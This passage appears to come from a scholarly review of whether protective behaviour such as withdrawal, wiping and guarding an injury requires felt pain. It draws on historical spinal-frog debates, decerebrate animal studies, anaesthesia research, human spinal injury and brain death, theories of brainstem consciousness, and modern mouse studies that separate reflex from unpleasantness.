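In 1858 he cut lower still, dividing the spinal cord just behind the skull. *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* reports that he touched this frog with a needle on each side of the lower back and on each shoulder. Each time, the hind foot on that side came up and passed its toes over the spot, so aimed wiping had survived every cut in the series.

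By 1877 Lewes was much more careful about anatomy, and he gives the clearest account of what an intact medulla adds. In a passage that Klein quotes, a frog that has lost everything above the medulla still breathes, struggles when grasped, and turns over at once if put on its back. A frog that has also lost the medulla lies there helplessly. Paton's frogs fit this pattern, because the one that kept more of the medulla tried to get up and the one that kept less did not. With only one frog at each level, though, the difference could be chance. Klein also warns that an 1898 diagram of the same results is ambiguous about which cut stops a frog from righting itself.

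Righting returns a frog to a posture from which the whole animal can escape, whereas withdrawal moves only one part of the body away from a stimulus. Righting requires the trunk and all four legs to work together, and it depends on information about which way up the frog is.

Lewes also described how the medullary frog's response to a light touch on the eye grows with repetition. At first the eyelid closes. After three or four touches the foreleg comes up to push the irritant away, and if the touching continues, the head turns aside. The frog never hops or crawls away, as it would if it still had its cerebellum. But both of Paton's frogs with cuts through the medulla crawled, one of them "to a considerable distance" after he had pinned its foot to the table and let go. The two men may have irritated their frogs differently, and neither measured the strength of the irritation.

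Mammals that have lost all of the brain above the medulla can also cry out. Lewes reported that young rabbits, dogs and cats in this state cried when he or others pinched their tails. A cry could bring a parent or startle an attacker, so it may protect an animal that can't get away by itself.

### Frogs without cerebral hemispheres

A frog keeps almost all its abilities when experimenters remove only its cerebral hemispheres. According to Huxley's summary, it can see, swallow, jump, swim and keep its balance in difficult positions. When Paton laid such a frog on its back, it immediately turned over and then made several leaps. It also croaked at the harmless touch of a finger between its shoulder blades, so an animal's cry after a pinch may not be a response to harm.

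These frogs do almost nothing unprompted. Paton's frog sat in shallow water for weeks with its legs drawn up. Such a frog can escape an irritant very competently, but Huxley noted that it won't eat unless someone puts meat into its throat, so it can starve beside its food.

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz showed in 1869 how flexible the escape can be. Klein relates that when Goltz irritated the hind legs of a frog without cerebral hemispheres, it hopped towards the light of a distant window. When he put a barrier in the way, the frog hopped around it, and when he moved the barrier to block that route, it found another. The frog still had its optic lobes, so it could presumably use vision to avoid the barrier.

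In Goltz's best-known experiment, a brainless frog under water swims towards the surface. If an inverted jar blocks its way, it swims back down, out from under the rim, and up to the air. Klein calls the animal pithed and decapitated but doesn't give the level of the cut. The frog probably had more than its spinal cord left, since Huxley lists swimming among the abilities that survive the loss of the hemispheres, and a frog with a cut below the medulla can't even turn itself over. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a frog can do without hemispheres, but not evidence that a frog with only a spinal cord could escape the jar.

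### Decerebrate cats and rats

Decerebrate mammals keep most of the brainstem attached to the spinal cord. Sherrington described cats in this condition that turned the head towards the stimulated part, drew back their lips, snapped their jaws, and made angry or plaintive sounds. Woodworth and Sherrington (1904), in *A pseudaffective reflex and its spinal path*, called this behaviour "pseudaffective", meaning that it resembles an expression of emotion.

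The signal for these responses travels up the cord to the brainstem and back down. The National Academies chapter therefore calls the reflex "spino-bulbo-spinal", after the bulb, an old name for the medulla. Because of this route, a stimulus to one hind foot can involve the face, the voice and the other limbs. Snapping at whatever is holding the foot could protect the cat when withdrawal has failed, since flexing the leg can't pull a foot out of another animal's jaws.

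Researchers can inject formalin, a formaldehyde solution, under the skin of a decerebrate rat's paw to test whether the animal also looks after a lasting injury, which a quick pinch doesn't show. An intact rat flinches, lifts and licks the paw, and keeps its weight off it. This behaviour has an early phase of a few minutes and, after a lull, a late phase that can last for an hour.

In 1992, Matthies and Franklin published the result of this test in decerebrate rats as *Formalin pain is expressed in decerebrate rats but not attenuated by morphine*. "Pain" in the title refers to the rats' scored behaviour. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test*, a McGill University thesis from the same year, used cuts at successive levels and concluded that the behavioural response is complete within the brainstem.

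Morphine normally reduces the formalin response but fails to do so in decerebrate rats, which suggests that this effect works through the forebrain. If so, the forebrain can influence whether an intact rat lifts and licks a sore paw, even though rats can do both without it.

Cutting the spinal cord has a much larger effect. *Standardization of the rat paw formalin test for the evaluation of analgesics* reports that it abolished the late phase but only partly reduced flinching in the early phase. *Behavioral and anatomical characterization of the bilateral sciatic nerve chronic constriction (bCCI)* notes that decerebrate animals can show lifting and guarding, but spinal animals cannot, though they do withdraw the limb. Guarding a wound thus seems to need the brainstem.

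*TIAM1-mediated synaptic plasticity underlies comorbid depression–like and ketamine antidepressant–like actions* sorts the behaviours differently. It classifies licking, prolonged lifting and guarding in mice as "affective-motivational", meaning that they show the animal is motivated to end an unpleasant sensation. It contrasts them with the withdrawals of decerebrate rodents, which stop as soon as the stimulus does.

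The disagreement is partly about the stimulus, and both observations can be true. A pinprick ends when the experimenter lifts the pin, but formalin stays in the tissue and inflames it, so a decerebrate rat that licks its paw half an hour later is responding to a continuing signal. But if the brainstem can produce licking and guarding after formalin, seeing them in an intact mouse doesn't show that its forebrain took part.

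Experiments on decerebrate mammals typically last a few hours or a day, after which the researchers must kill the animal. They can observe it guarding a fresh injury, but they can't tell whether it would keep guarding the injury for the days or weeks that healing takes.

### The dose of anaesthetic that stops movement

A patient who is unconscious under anaesthetic may still move when the surgeon cuts. Anaesthetists use this movement to measure the potency of inhaled anaesthetics. Their standard measure, the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), is the concentration in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of subjects don't move in response to a noxious stimulus. The stimulus is usually a skin incision in humans and often a tail clamp in rats.

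Researchers can test each rat repeatedly. They hold the anaesthetic concentration steady long enough for the lungs and nervous system to equalise, then apply the clamp and look for movement. If a rat moves at 1.2% and lies still at 1.4%, its threshold is about 1.3%, and the average of these thresholds is the group's MAC. A patient receives only one incision, so researchers give different patients different concentrations and fit a curve to find the concentration at which half would move.

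People stop responding to spoken commands at a much lower dose, roughly a third of the MAC for isoflurane, a common anaesthetic. Between these two doses, a person may not respond to a voice but will still pull away from a blade.

In 1993, the American anaesthetist Ira Rampil, with Mason and Singh, removed the forebrain from rats and found that the dose of isoflurane needed to stop this movement, its MAC, stayed about the same. The following year Rampil cooled the spinal cord in rats, cut it across, and again found no change in MAC below the cut. These results count against the assumption that anaesthetics stop the movement by acting on the brain, where they cause unconsciousness.

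The simplest explanation is that the spinal cord produces the movement and the anaesthetic stops it by acting there. This agrees with the observation in *Mechanical Conflict System* that decerebrate, spinal and anaesthetised rats all respond reflexively to noxious stimuli. It also means that a patient's stillness during surgery mainly shows that the anaesthetic has suppressed activity in the spinal cord.

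However, MAC is a crude measure of protection because it is based on whether the animal moved, not whether the movement freed its tail from the clamp. Two groups of rats with the same MAC could differ greatly in how well they escape. An unchanged MAC also does not prove that the brain has no influence on the reflex, because the brain's excitatory and inhibitory signals could cancel out.

### People whose spinal cord works without the brain

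When a complete spinal cord injury has removed all sensation from a person's leg, the leg still withdraws from a noxious stimulus to the sole, according to *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*. The person can watch this happen and, unlike a frog, report that they felt nothing in the leg.

This is the most direct human evidence that withdrawal doesn't depend on pain the person can report. The person's report comes from the brain, above the injury, so it can't show whether the spinal cord below feels anything.

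Franz and colleagues found that the reflex in such a leg is also much larger than normal. After spinal shock has passed, even light contact can trigger flexion spasms in some people. These spasms can throw a leg off a wheelchair's footrest or rub the skin raw against bedding, so a reflex that protects people with an intact spinal cord can itself cause injury.

Brain death is the nearest human equivalent of a cut at the top of the spinal cord. Doctors declare it when the whole brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working, so the person can't breathe without a ventilator. While the heart keeps beating, blood still reaches the spinal cord, which can still produce movements.

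Reported rates of spontaneous or reflex movements after brain death vary. Saposnik and colleagues (2000) found them in 15 of 38 people (39%), while Döşemeci and colleagues (2004) found them in 18 of 134 (13%). Part of the gap may come from how and when the doctors looked, because the movements are often small and may appear only for a limited time. The most common movement in the earlier series was a jerk of the fingers, which is easy to miss.

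Neither figure is a rate of protective withdrawal. Some of the movements resemble it, such as the triple flexion response, in which a stimulus to the foot bends the hip, knee and ankle together. Others protect nothing, such as the rare Lazarus sign, in which both arms rise from the bed and may cross over the chest, sometimes when a doctor bends the neck or disconnects the ventilator. The spinal cord can produce this movement alone, so it is compatible with a diagnosis of brain death, though relatives can easily mistake it for a sign of life.

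Humans whose spinal cord is isolated from the brain show withdrawal reflexes, but nothing like the frog's accurate wiping of an irritant from its skin. This may be a real difference between species, since human limb movements depend more on the brain. It may also be that few people have looked, because researchers don't put acid on patients' skin to test for wiping.

The table gives the lowest level that the experiments show is enough to produce each behaviour. A level that is enough in one species may not be enough in another.

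| Behaviour | Sufficient level | Where researchers have seen it | After a lower cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Spinal cord | Frogs, kittens, rats, humans | Lost when the cord segments serving the limb are disconnected |
| Aimed wiping | Spinal cord | Frogs; turtles scratch in a similar way | Not known |
| Righting | Cord and medulla | Frogs | A spinal frog stays on its back |
| Vocalising | Cord and medulla | Young rabbits, dogs and cats | Lost, because the cord has no connection to the muscles of the voice |
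| Guarding an injury | Cord and brainstem | Rats | Absent in spinal animals |

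## Can a spinal cord or a brainstem feel?

A spinal frog that wipes acid off its back is an example of protection without felt pain only if its spinal cord feels nothing. Pflüger thought the cord does feel, and physiologists argued about this for the rest of the nineteenth century. The same doubt applies to the brainstem in decerebrate animals, and it is harder to dismiss there.

### The argument from choice

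Lewes gave Pflüger's view its clearest defence. As Klein reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Choosing a means to an end is a mark of sensation and volition.
2. A frog that has lost the foot it first used to wipe off acid will use the other one, even if its cord has no connection to its brain. This is a choice of means.
3. The frog therefore has sensation and volition.
4. It has no working brain, so its spinal cord must produce them.

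A "mark" here is a fairly reliable sign but not proof. Klein borrows an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which a card in a library catalogue is good evidence that the book is on the shelf, even though some cards remain after their books are gone.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Lewes had changed. In 1858 he looked for two marks, choice and spontaneity, by which he meant acting from an inward impulse without an outside stimulus. But frogs without cerebral hemispheres do almost nothing unprompted, and he later dropped spontaneity, arguing that it had no sharp boundary. A dog that wags its tail at the sight of its master is responding to a stimulus, and so is a dog with a divided spinal cord that wags its tail when someone tickles its belly, yet people call only the first wag spontaneous. This is a fair point, though Lewes also needed to drop the test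 because his frogs failed it.

In *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), Huxley quotes Pflüger as saying that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls, one in the half that cries and bites and another in the half behind the cut. Huxley thought that anyone who believed in a frog's soul ought to agree, and he used this strange consequence to argue against the belief. If someone cut a frog in two and sent the pieces a hundred miles in opposite directions, both would still act purposively, so the soul would have to stretch or divide, as matter does.

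### Had the brain trained the cord?

The German philosopher Rudolf Lotze offered an explanation of the experiments that didn't assume the spinal cord could feel. He suggested that the nervous system had learned these movements while the brain was still attached. On this view, the headless frog repeats complicated habits that look purposeful only because they once served a purpose.

The usual reply was the experiment with the leg held straight up, a problem that Huxley agreed a frog could not have met in its ordinary life. Lewes also pointed to infants born without a brain who had cried and sucked, because no brain had ever trained the rest of their nervous system. However, at least one of the best-documented of these infants had a normal medulla, so such cases are better evidence about the brainstem than about the cord.

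The result with the held leg refutes Lotze's explanation if he meant that the cord stores a separate habit for each posture, but it doesn't rule out mechanical explanations in general. A circuit that combines the position of the irritated skin with the angles of the leg's joints would produce a suitable wipe even in a posture new to the frog, just as a calculator can do a sum nobody has typed before. Frogs aim badly after losing sensation from the wiping leg, which fits this kind of explanation.

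### Huxley's insensible machine

Huxley accepted that the frogs acted purposively but denied that this was a sign of feeling. In 1870 he compared the spinal cord to a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour when its owner presses a button, because a simple push sets off a complicated and useful sequence in both. He called the question of the frog's consciousness "a totally insoluble problem".

Four years later, in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley was much more confident. He began with people whose spinal cords had been cut, who feel nothing below the injury although their legs still draw up. They stay conscious however close to the brain the injury is, whereas pressure on the front part of the brain, or extensive damage to it, abolishes consciousness. Huxley concluded that human consciousness probably depends on the front part of the brain, and that the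 same is probably true of other vertebrates. He therefore thought a frog's spinal cord was unlikely to be conscious, and took the frog's skilful wiping to show that a mechanism can serve a purpose without feeling anything.

Huxley also described a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the head, a patient of the physician Ernest Mesnet. During episodes that lasted 15 to 30 hours, the man walked, ate, smoked and wrote letters, but showed no sign of pain when pricked with pins or given strong electric shocks. Mesnet once pulled away the sheets of paper one after another as the man wrote on them. The man kept writing, then made corrections on the last sheet where the missing words would have been, although it was blank except for his signature. Huxley admitted that he couldn't prove the sergeant was unconscious. But the case shows that complicated behaviour can continue without the usual responses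 to injury, which is the reverse of what happens in a spinal frog.

Huxley concluded from this that consciousness never causes any movement, even in an intact animal or a human. He compared it to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. If it is true, felt pain has never protected anyone. But the view doesn't follow from the experiments. If a frog can hop without consciousness, then hopping doesn't require consciousness, but consciousness could still affect movement in frogs that have it.

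Lewes answered in 1877 that the loss of a function after damage to an organ doesn't show that the organ performs it alone. Destroying the medulla stops breathing, for example, but breathing also requires lungs and blood. He also accused his opponents of arguing in a circle. They said that only the brain feels because reflexes continue without it, and that reflexes involve no feeling because they continue without the brain. Lewes compared them to a man who insists that gold exists only in Mexico and Peru and, when shown a nugget from California, declares it a different metal.

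The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who had no other reason to think that only the brain feels. Huxley did have another reason, because he relied on what injured people said about their legs.

### Does the headless frog have to count?

Lewes's most general argument is a dilemma. If some behaviour is a mark of feeling, Lewes was confident that he could find it in a headless frog, which must therefore feel. If no behaviour is a mark of feeling, nobody has any reason to think that an intact frog or another person feels.

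Lewes illustrated it with a frog whose spinal cord he had cut about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the body, the frog crawled with its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he put acid on the hind legs, they made crawling movements while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if stillness proved the hind legs had lost all volition, it proved the same about the front legs. This is a good objection to treating stillness as proof, but he left out other differences between the two halves. For example, only the front half can eat or start moving without a prompt.

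Those differences are a problem for the dilemma. A frog with only a spinal cord can't turn itself over or find its way around a barrier. Someone could treat getting around a barrier as the mark of feeling, and so attribute feeling to the intact frog but not the spinal one. Lewes could reply that this mark looks chosen to give the desired answer. He could add that some demanding marks don't exclude the cord, since vertebrate spinal cords have a basic capacity for conditioning, according to *Deciphering animal pain*. Even so, the position is consistent, and the dilemma was supposed to show that no consistent position existed.

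The dilemma also depends on treating behaviour as the only evidence of feeling. People believe that others feel partly because others have the same kind of brain. An intact frog shares some human behaviour and some of the brain structures that human feeling seems to depend on, while the isolated part of a spinal frog shares only some of the behaviour, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But this comparison requires knowing which structures human feeling depends on, and researchers learn this largely by asking people what they feel.

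### How the dispute ended

Physiologists agreed fairly quickly about which cuts removed which abilities, but not about what the surviving abilities meant. The American psychologist William James complained that the same evidence allowed people to "level up or level down". They could reason from the intact frog to the spinal one and conclude that both are conscious agents, or from the spinal frog to the intact one and conclude that both are machines.

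Klein argues that no experiment could have settled this directly, because each side started from its own assumption about whether behaviour is a mark of consciousness. The debate changed as research on reflexes flourished. By 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon could give students instructions for Pflüger's experiment and simply tell them that purposive movements need not be intended. His only explanation was close to Lotze's, which the experiment with the held leg had already discredited. In 1930 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote a dissertation on extending the idea of the reflex to all behaviour.

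In the abstract of the journal version, Klein attributes the outcome to a research programme "that came to seem more fruitful on the whole". Fruitfulness is a good reason to study the spinal cord without mentioning feelings, but it isn't evidence that the cord has none. Klein also treats the rival positions on whether consciousness controls behaviour as conventions, which are neither true nor false. That is hard to accept for the narrower question of whether a spinal frog feels the acid, because the frog either feels something or doesn't, even if nobody can find out which.

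### What a paralysed person can report

Huxley relied on what people with spinal cord injuries say, and their reports are still the best evidence that withdrawal can happen without pain. But these reports come from the brain, which the injury has cut off from the leg, so a person would report feeling nothing even if the isolated cord did feel something. Lewes liked the answer one patient gave when the surgeon John Hunter asked whether he felt the prick that made his leg kick: "No: but you see my leg does." Lewes took this almost literally, writing that if a freshly amputated arm grabbed the anatomist's scalpel and pushed it away, he would have to admit that the arm felt something, although its former owner did not.

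Huxley conceded that logic could not refute someone who believed in a separate consciousness below the injury, but he thought it reasonable to ignore what could never show itself. Pflüger's view, however, predicts a separate consciousness that could never report itself, so the absence of a report isn't evidence against his view.

Human evidence gives better reasons to doubt that the cord feels pain. According to *Deciphering animal pain*, higher brain systems produce the conscious experience of pain in humans, while the cord processes and adjusts nociceptive signals. Brain damage can change almost any aspect of the experience people report, whereas cord damage mainly removes sensation from the body below the injury. This evidence doesn't rule out a second experience in the cord that people can't report, but it doesn't require one either, and the wiping has other explanations.

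Lewes claimed less than his opponents often assumed. He held that pain, pleasure, hope and terror are special kinds of sensibility that depend mainly on organs at the front of the animal, and that the spinal cord has some simpler kind of sensation. Even if he was right, a spinal frog could be protecting itself without feeling pain, though it would still feel something.

### The case for a conscious brainstem

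Some modern researchers argue that a brainstem can support feeling. One of them, Merker (2007), uses "consciousness" in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* to mean whatever makes any experience possible, even a vague one. By this definition, a creature that feels something is conscious even if it never notices the feeling.

Merker places the key machinery for consciousness in the upper brainstem, in a region that runs from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon, which contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. At the top of this region, the superior colliculi combine maps of where sights, sounds and touches come from, and also receive signals about pain. At the bottom, the hypothalamus helps regulate feeding, defence and other motivated behaviour. An animal can't approach food and flee at the same time, so some system has to bring together its needs, targets and possible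 actions. He thinks consciousness arises in this system, while the cortex makes its contents richer.

Some of his evidence comes from surgery for epilepsy. Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper operated under local anaesthetic so that they could talk to their patients while removing parts of the cortex. Their 1954 book drew on 750 such operations, and they were struck that removing even large areas never interrupted a patient's consciousness. They also triggered many kinds of seizure by stimulating the cortex, but never the full pattern of an absence seizure, in which consciousness lapses for a few seconds. Other researchers produced that pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus. These patients all kept much of their cortex, though, so the operations don't show that a person could lose all of it and stay conscious.

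Merker also uses an experiment on cats to argue that an ability lost with the cortex may have depended on the brainstem. A cat that has lost the visual areas of one hemisphere seems blind to everything on the opposite side. If the experimenter then removes the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, on the side opposite the first injury, the cat starts turning towards moving objects in its blind field again. The first injury had upset the balance between the two colliculi, and the second partly restored it. The cat still can't tell visual patterns apart, and turning towards an object doesn't prove that it consciously sees anything.

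#### Children with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a sac of fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres. *Hydranencephaly* puts it at about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies and notes that the midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum usually survive. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes Merker's account of a week he spent in 2004 with five families whose affected children were between 10 months and 5 years old. He recorded four hours of video and also read more than 26,000 messages from a worldwide group of parents and carers. He concluded that the children were awake and also responsive in a way that ordinary neurological examination counts as conscious. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the four children they assessed.

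The evidence from these children is inconclusive for several reasons. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that some cortex remained, including part of a frontal lobe visible on a scan, and that it might have produced whatever awareness they had. Families who join a support group and travel together may also have unusually responsive children. And a nervous system that develops without a cortex may organise itself differently from one that loses its cortex later.

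Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this*, raises a more basic objection. He agrees that the midbrain is crucial to being awake, but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness, the state of feeling something. A child who smiles at a familiar voice is certainly awake, but whether the child feels anything depends on whether such responses are a sign of feeling, which is what Pflüger and Huxley disagreed about.

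Adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically enter a vegetative state, in which they have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. This seems to count against Merker's theory. He replies that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives signals from the cortex. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can count responsive patients as support and attribute the unresponsiveness of others to a disrupted brainstem.

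#### Is that enough for pain?

Accounts that place pain in the cortex rely mainly on self-reports and imaging, but a correlation between unpleasantness and insula activity doesn't show that unpleasantness requires the insula. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient who had lost the insula on both sides and still insisted, with some humour, that he had a sense of self. According to the article, this refutes only theories that require the insula. The rest of his cortex might have produced his sense of self.

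*Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a scientific opinion on pregnant livestock, notes that most consciousness research assumes, almost without question, that consciousness depends on the cortex. A decisive test would need someone without a cortex to say whether a stimulus hurt, but speech depends on the cortex. Merker's evidence makes it plausible that a brainstem without much cortex supports some experience, though it is weaker evidence that this experience includes pain. It is still strong enough to affect medical care. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* concludes that doctors shouldn't assume children with hydranencephaly can do without pain relief during invasive procedures.

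#### Why decerebrate animals are weaker evidence

If Merker may be right, a decerebrate rat that licks its injured paw is a less certain example of protection without felt pain than a spinal rat that pulls its paw away. The spinal rat's hind paw has no connection to the cortex or the upper brainstem. Anyone who thinks the rat feels pain in that paw has to believe that the spinal cord alone can produce pain, which even Lewes did not clearly believe.

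The usual decerebrate cut splits Merker's system and leaves only the lower part connected to the body, while the higher cut also leaves the superior colliculi connected. His argument therefore applies less well to a typical decerebrate cat than to a child with hydranencephaly, whose midbrain and thalamus are usually intact.

| Preparation | If the cord can feel | If the upper brainstem is enough | If pain needs the cortex |
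|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal, below the cut | Some sensation | No felt pain | No felt pain |
| Decerebrate, cut between the colliculi | Some sensation | Uncertain, because the cut splits the system | No felt pain |
| Decorticate | Some sensation | Felt pain is possible | No felt pain |

Silverman and colleagues' view that decerebrate mammals have neither pain nor consciousness may well be correct, but it assumes that the brainstem account is wrong. The same is true of Huxley's view that frogs without cerebral hemispheres are examples of insensible machines. Those frogs kept the whole upper brainstem, and on Merker's account, a conscious animal would be expected to avoid obstacles as skillfully as they did.

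The most impressive protective behaviour, such as guarding a wound, comes from animals that might feel something, while the animals most likely to feel nothing only withdraw, wipe or scratch.

### Isolated brain tissue today

Researchers now face Pflüger's question in people who have had a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. The surgeon disconnects a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leaves most of it alive in the skull. The patient goes on talking and living with the other hemisphere. If the disconnected hemisphere had experiences, it could not express them. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) uses the term "islands of awareness" for consciousness in tissue with no sensory input or motor output.

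An isolated hemisphere has the tissue that most theories link to consciousness, which a spinal frog's cord lacks. But unlike the cord, it produces no behaviour, so researchers have to look for signs of consciousness in its neural activity.

Studies have found conflicting evidence about whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious. The 2026 study found that the hemisphere keeps activity in the default-mode network, a group of regions that tend to be active together when a person is resting. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), also found organised networks but interpreted them as a sign of reduced consciousness. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) recorded slow waves there while the patients were awake. These waves resemble those of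 deep sleep, when people are usually unaware of their surroundings. They make rich experience in the hemisphere less likely but don't rule out experience, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

Similar questions arise about cerebral organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, notes that organoids produce electrical activity, respond to light and can make a muscle contract when connected to a spinal cord. By ten months, the electrical activity of some organoids resembles recordings from premature babies. The muscle contraction is no better evidence of feeling than a spinal reflex. Unlike an isolated hemisphere, an organoid never developed as part of a person with a body and a past, which the 2025 study gives as a reason to treat the two cases separately.

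Researchers know what slow waves usually mean because they have recorded them in people who could later describe what they experienced. They can't calibrate a similar measure for the spinal cord, since nobody has been able to describe an experience that took place in the cord alone.

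## Can the reflex be separated from unpleasantness in an intact nervous system?

Cutting the spinal cord stops the brain from feeling an injured leg, but it also stops everything else the brain does for that leg. Researchers can now silence or kill one group of neurons in a rodent whose nervous system is otherwise intact, then check whether the animal still pulls its paw away from harm and still avoids whatever hurt it. In several of these experiments, the animals kept the reflex but lost most of the avoidance.

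### Mice that withdraw but don't avoid

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, studied the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps mark events as good or bad. They recorded neurons in nine mice using miniature head-mounted microscopes and a protein that glows when a cell is active. Noxious heat, cold and pinpricks each excited between 13% and 15% of the recorded neurons. These groups overlapped and together made up 24% of the neurons. Many of the same neurons also responded to other unpleasant stimuli, such as a bitter taste or a puff of air in the face, but about 6% of all recorded neurons responded only to noxious stimuli.

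The researchers silenced these neurons using mice in which any amygdala neuron that fired during a session of pinpricks made an artificial receptor. A drug that acts on this receptor then suppressed the neurons. The drug did not change the force needed to make a mouse withdraw its paw, and the mice pulled away from pinpricks about as often as before. But they attended to the paw less and made fewer attempts to escape. The drug had no such effect in mice without the receptor.

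The team also put mice for an hour on a track that was noxiously cold at one end and noxiously hot at the other. Untreated mice quickly learned to avoid both ends. Mice with the silenced neurons entered them more often and stayed longer. Their reflexes still worked but didn't keep them off a floor hotter than 42°C, so they had lost some protection.

The same thing happened in mice with chronic pain. Six weeks after a sciatic nerve injury, even a light touch made the mice withdraw and try to escape. Silencing the amygdala neurons that responded to light touch greatly reduced the escape behaviour, but the withdrawals stayed as oversensitive as before. Given a choice between a chilled floor and a neutral one, injured mice strongly avoided the cold, while those with silenced neurons showed almost no preference.

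Corder and colleagues conclude from where the mice went and what they did that these neurons are necessary for the unpleasantness of pain. But a mouse that lingers on a hot floor may find the heat less unpleasant, or it may find it just as unpleasant but fail to use that experience to choose where to go. Mice with these neurons silenced were as wary as usual of the exposed arms of a raised maze and developed a normal preference for sugar water, so they hadn't lost motivation in general. Reduced unpleasantness is therefore the more natural reading, though this doesn't rule out a narrower problem with learning from pain.

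Corder's group has since studied how morphine acts on the anterior cingulate cortex, another region linked to unpleasantness. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2025) reports that nerve injury in mice caused a lasting change in this region's activity. Morphine reversed the change and reduced behaviours such as licking and guarding, but didn't alter reflexes. The researchers then built a gene therapy that lets them suppress the opioid-sensitive neurons there, and this reproduced morphine's effect in mice with chronic pain. Penn Medicine, announcing the paper's publication in *Nature* in 2026, says the goal is pain relief with less risk of addiction. If the therapy works in people, they should keep their withdrawal reflexes.

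### A split that starts in the spinal cord

The reflex and the unpleasantness may depend on different neurons even before the signal reaches the brain. In *Identifying the pathways required for coping behaviours associated with sustained pain*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2019) killed mouse spinal neurons that had at some point used *Tac1*, the gene for the signalling molecule substance P. Pinches and burns normally make a mouse lick the injured skin for some time and avoid the place where it was hurt. The treated mice did neither, but they kept every defensive reflex the team tested.

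These neurons connect to the middle of the thalamus, both directly and through the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. Huang and colleagues found a similar division among nociceptors in the skin. When the mice received noxious mechanical stimuli, the reflex depended on one class and the licking on another.

Other evidence suggests that the separation is less complete. *Substance P-expressing Neurons in the Superficial Dorsal Horn* reports that silencing only the spinal neurons still using *Tac1* in adulthood made mice respond much less to cold and moderately weakened their withdrawal from a beam of heat. Huang and colleagues had also removed neurons that used the gene only during development, so the two experiments probably affected different populations. Some of the neurons that carry substance P may therefore contribute to withdrawal. Chen and colleagues' fast nociceptors also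 appear to feed both the reflex and the pathways for unpleasantness. The reflex and unpleasantness can share some neurons and still be separable if each also has neurons of its own.

### Rats that lick the paw but don't avoid the place

Learned place avoidance measures whether an animal stays away from somewhere it was hurt, after the stimulus has gone. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Let a rat explore connected compartments that look or feel different, and time how long it spends in each.
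2. Inject formalin into its paw and confine it to one compartment.
3. On a later day, without any injection, let it choose again.

The avoidance score is the time in the formalin compartment before conditioning minus the time there afterwards.

In 2001 the researchers Joshua Johansen, Howard Fields and Barton Manning used this test on rats after destroying neurons in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex. These rats flinched, lifted the injected paw and licked it as much as other rats did, but they avoided the compartment less. Destroying neurons farther back in the cingulate cortex didn't have this effect.

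*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* gives figures for the same kind of test. Rats that had a sham operation cut their time in the formalin compartment from 305 seconds to 184, a score of 121. Rats with cingulate lesions went from 316 seconds to 365, a score of −49. The lesioned rats didn't avoid the compartment, but they probably hadn't come to like it either, since the error on their score was larger than the score itself.

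A lesion could produce this result by damaging memory for places. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews a test that depends less on memory. Rats normally prefer the dark half of a box. The experimenter prods the injured paw whenever the rat is in the dark half and the healthy paw whenever it is in the light half, so the rat can protect its injured paw by staying out of the dark. Rats with cingulate lesions avoided the dark half less, although the injured paw stayed as sensitive to touch as before. Johansen and Fields reported in 2004 that artificially exciting cingulate neurons during conditioning made rats avoid a compartment where nothing had injured them, an effect that memory loss can't explain.

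Other researchers have repeated the lesion experiment in mice. In *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC*, the mice received carrageenan, a seaweed extract that inflames the paw. Cingulate lesions abolished place avoidance but did not detectably change the force that triggered withdrawal. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* tested withdrawal from heat, licking after formalin and sensitivity after nerve damage, and also concluded that the region matters for the unpleasantness of pain but not for its sensory side.

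However, the cingulate cortex can influence reflexes in animals with chronic pain. In *Electroacupuncture Relieves Neuropathic Pain by Suppressing ACC Pyramidal Activity via mGluR5 Inhibition*, suppressing the region's main excitatory neurons raised withdrawal thresholds in mice with an injured nerve but didn't change them in healthy mice. Perhaps nerve injury makes the cingulate cortex drive descending signals that strengthen the reflex. If so, a treatment aimed at unpleasantness might also weaken an oversensitive reflex, and the reflex would be easier to separate from unpleasantness in a healthy animal than in one with chronic pain.

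### Is licking a sign of unpleasantness?

Many of these studies treat licking as a sign that the animal is bothered, but decerebrate rats also lick a paw after a formalin injection. Either licking can occur without unpleasantness, or the brainstem can produce unpleasantness by itself.

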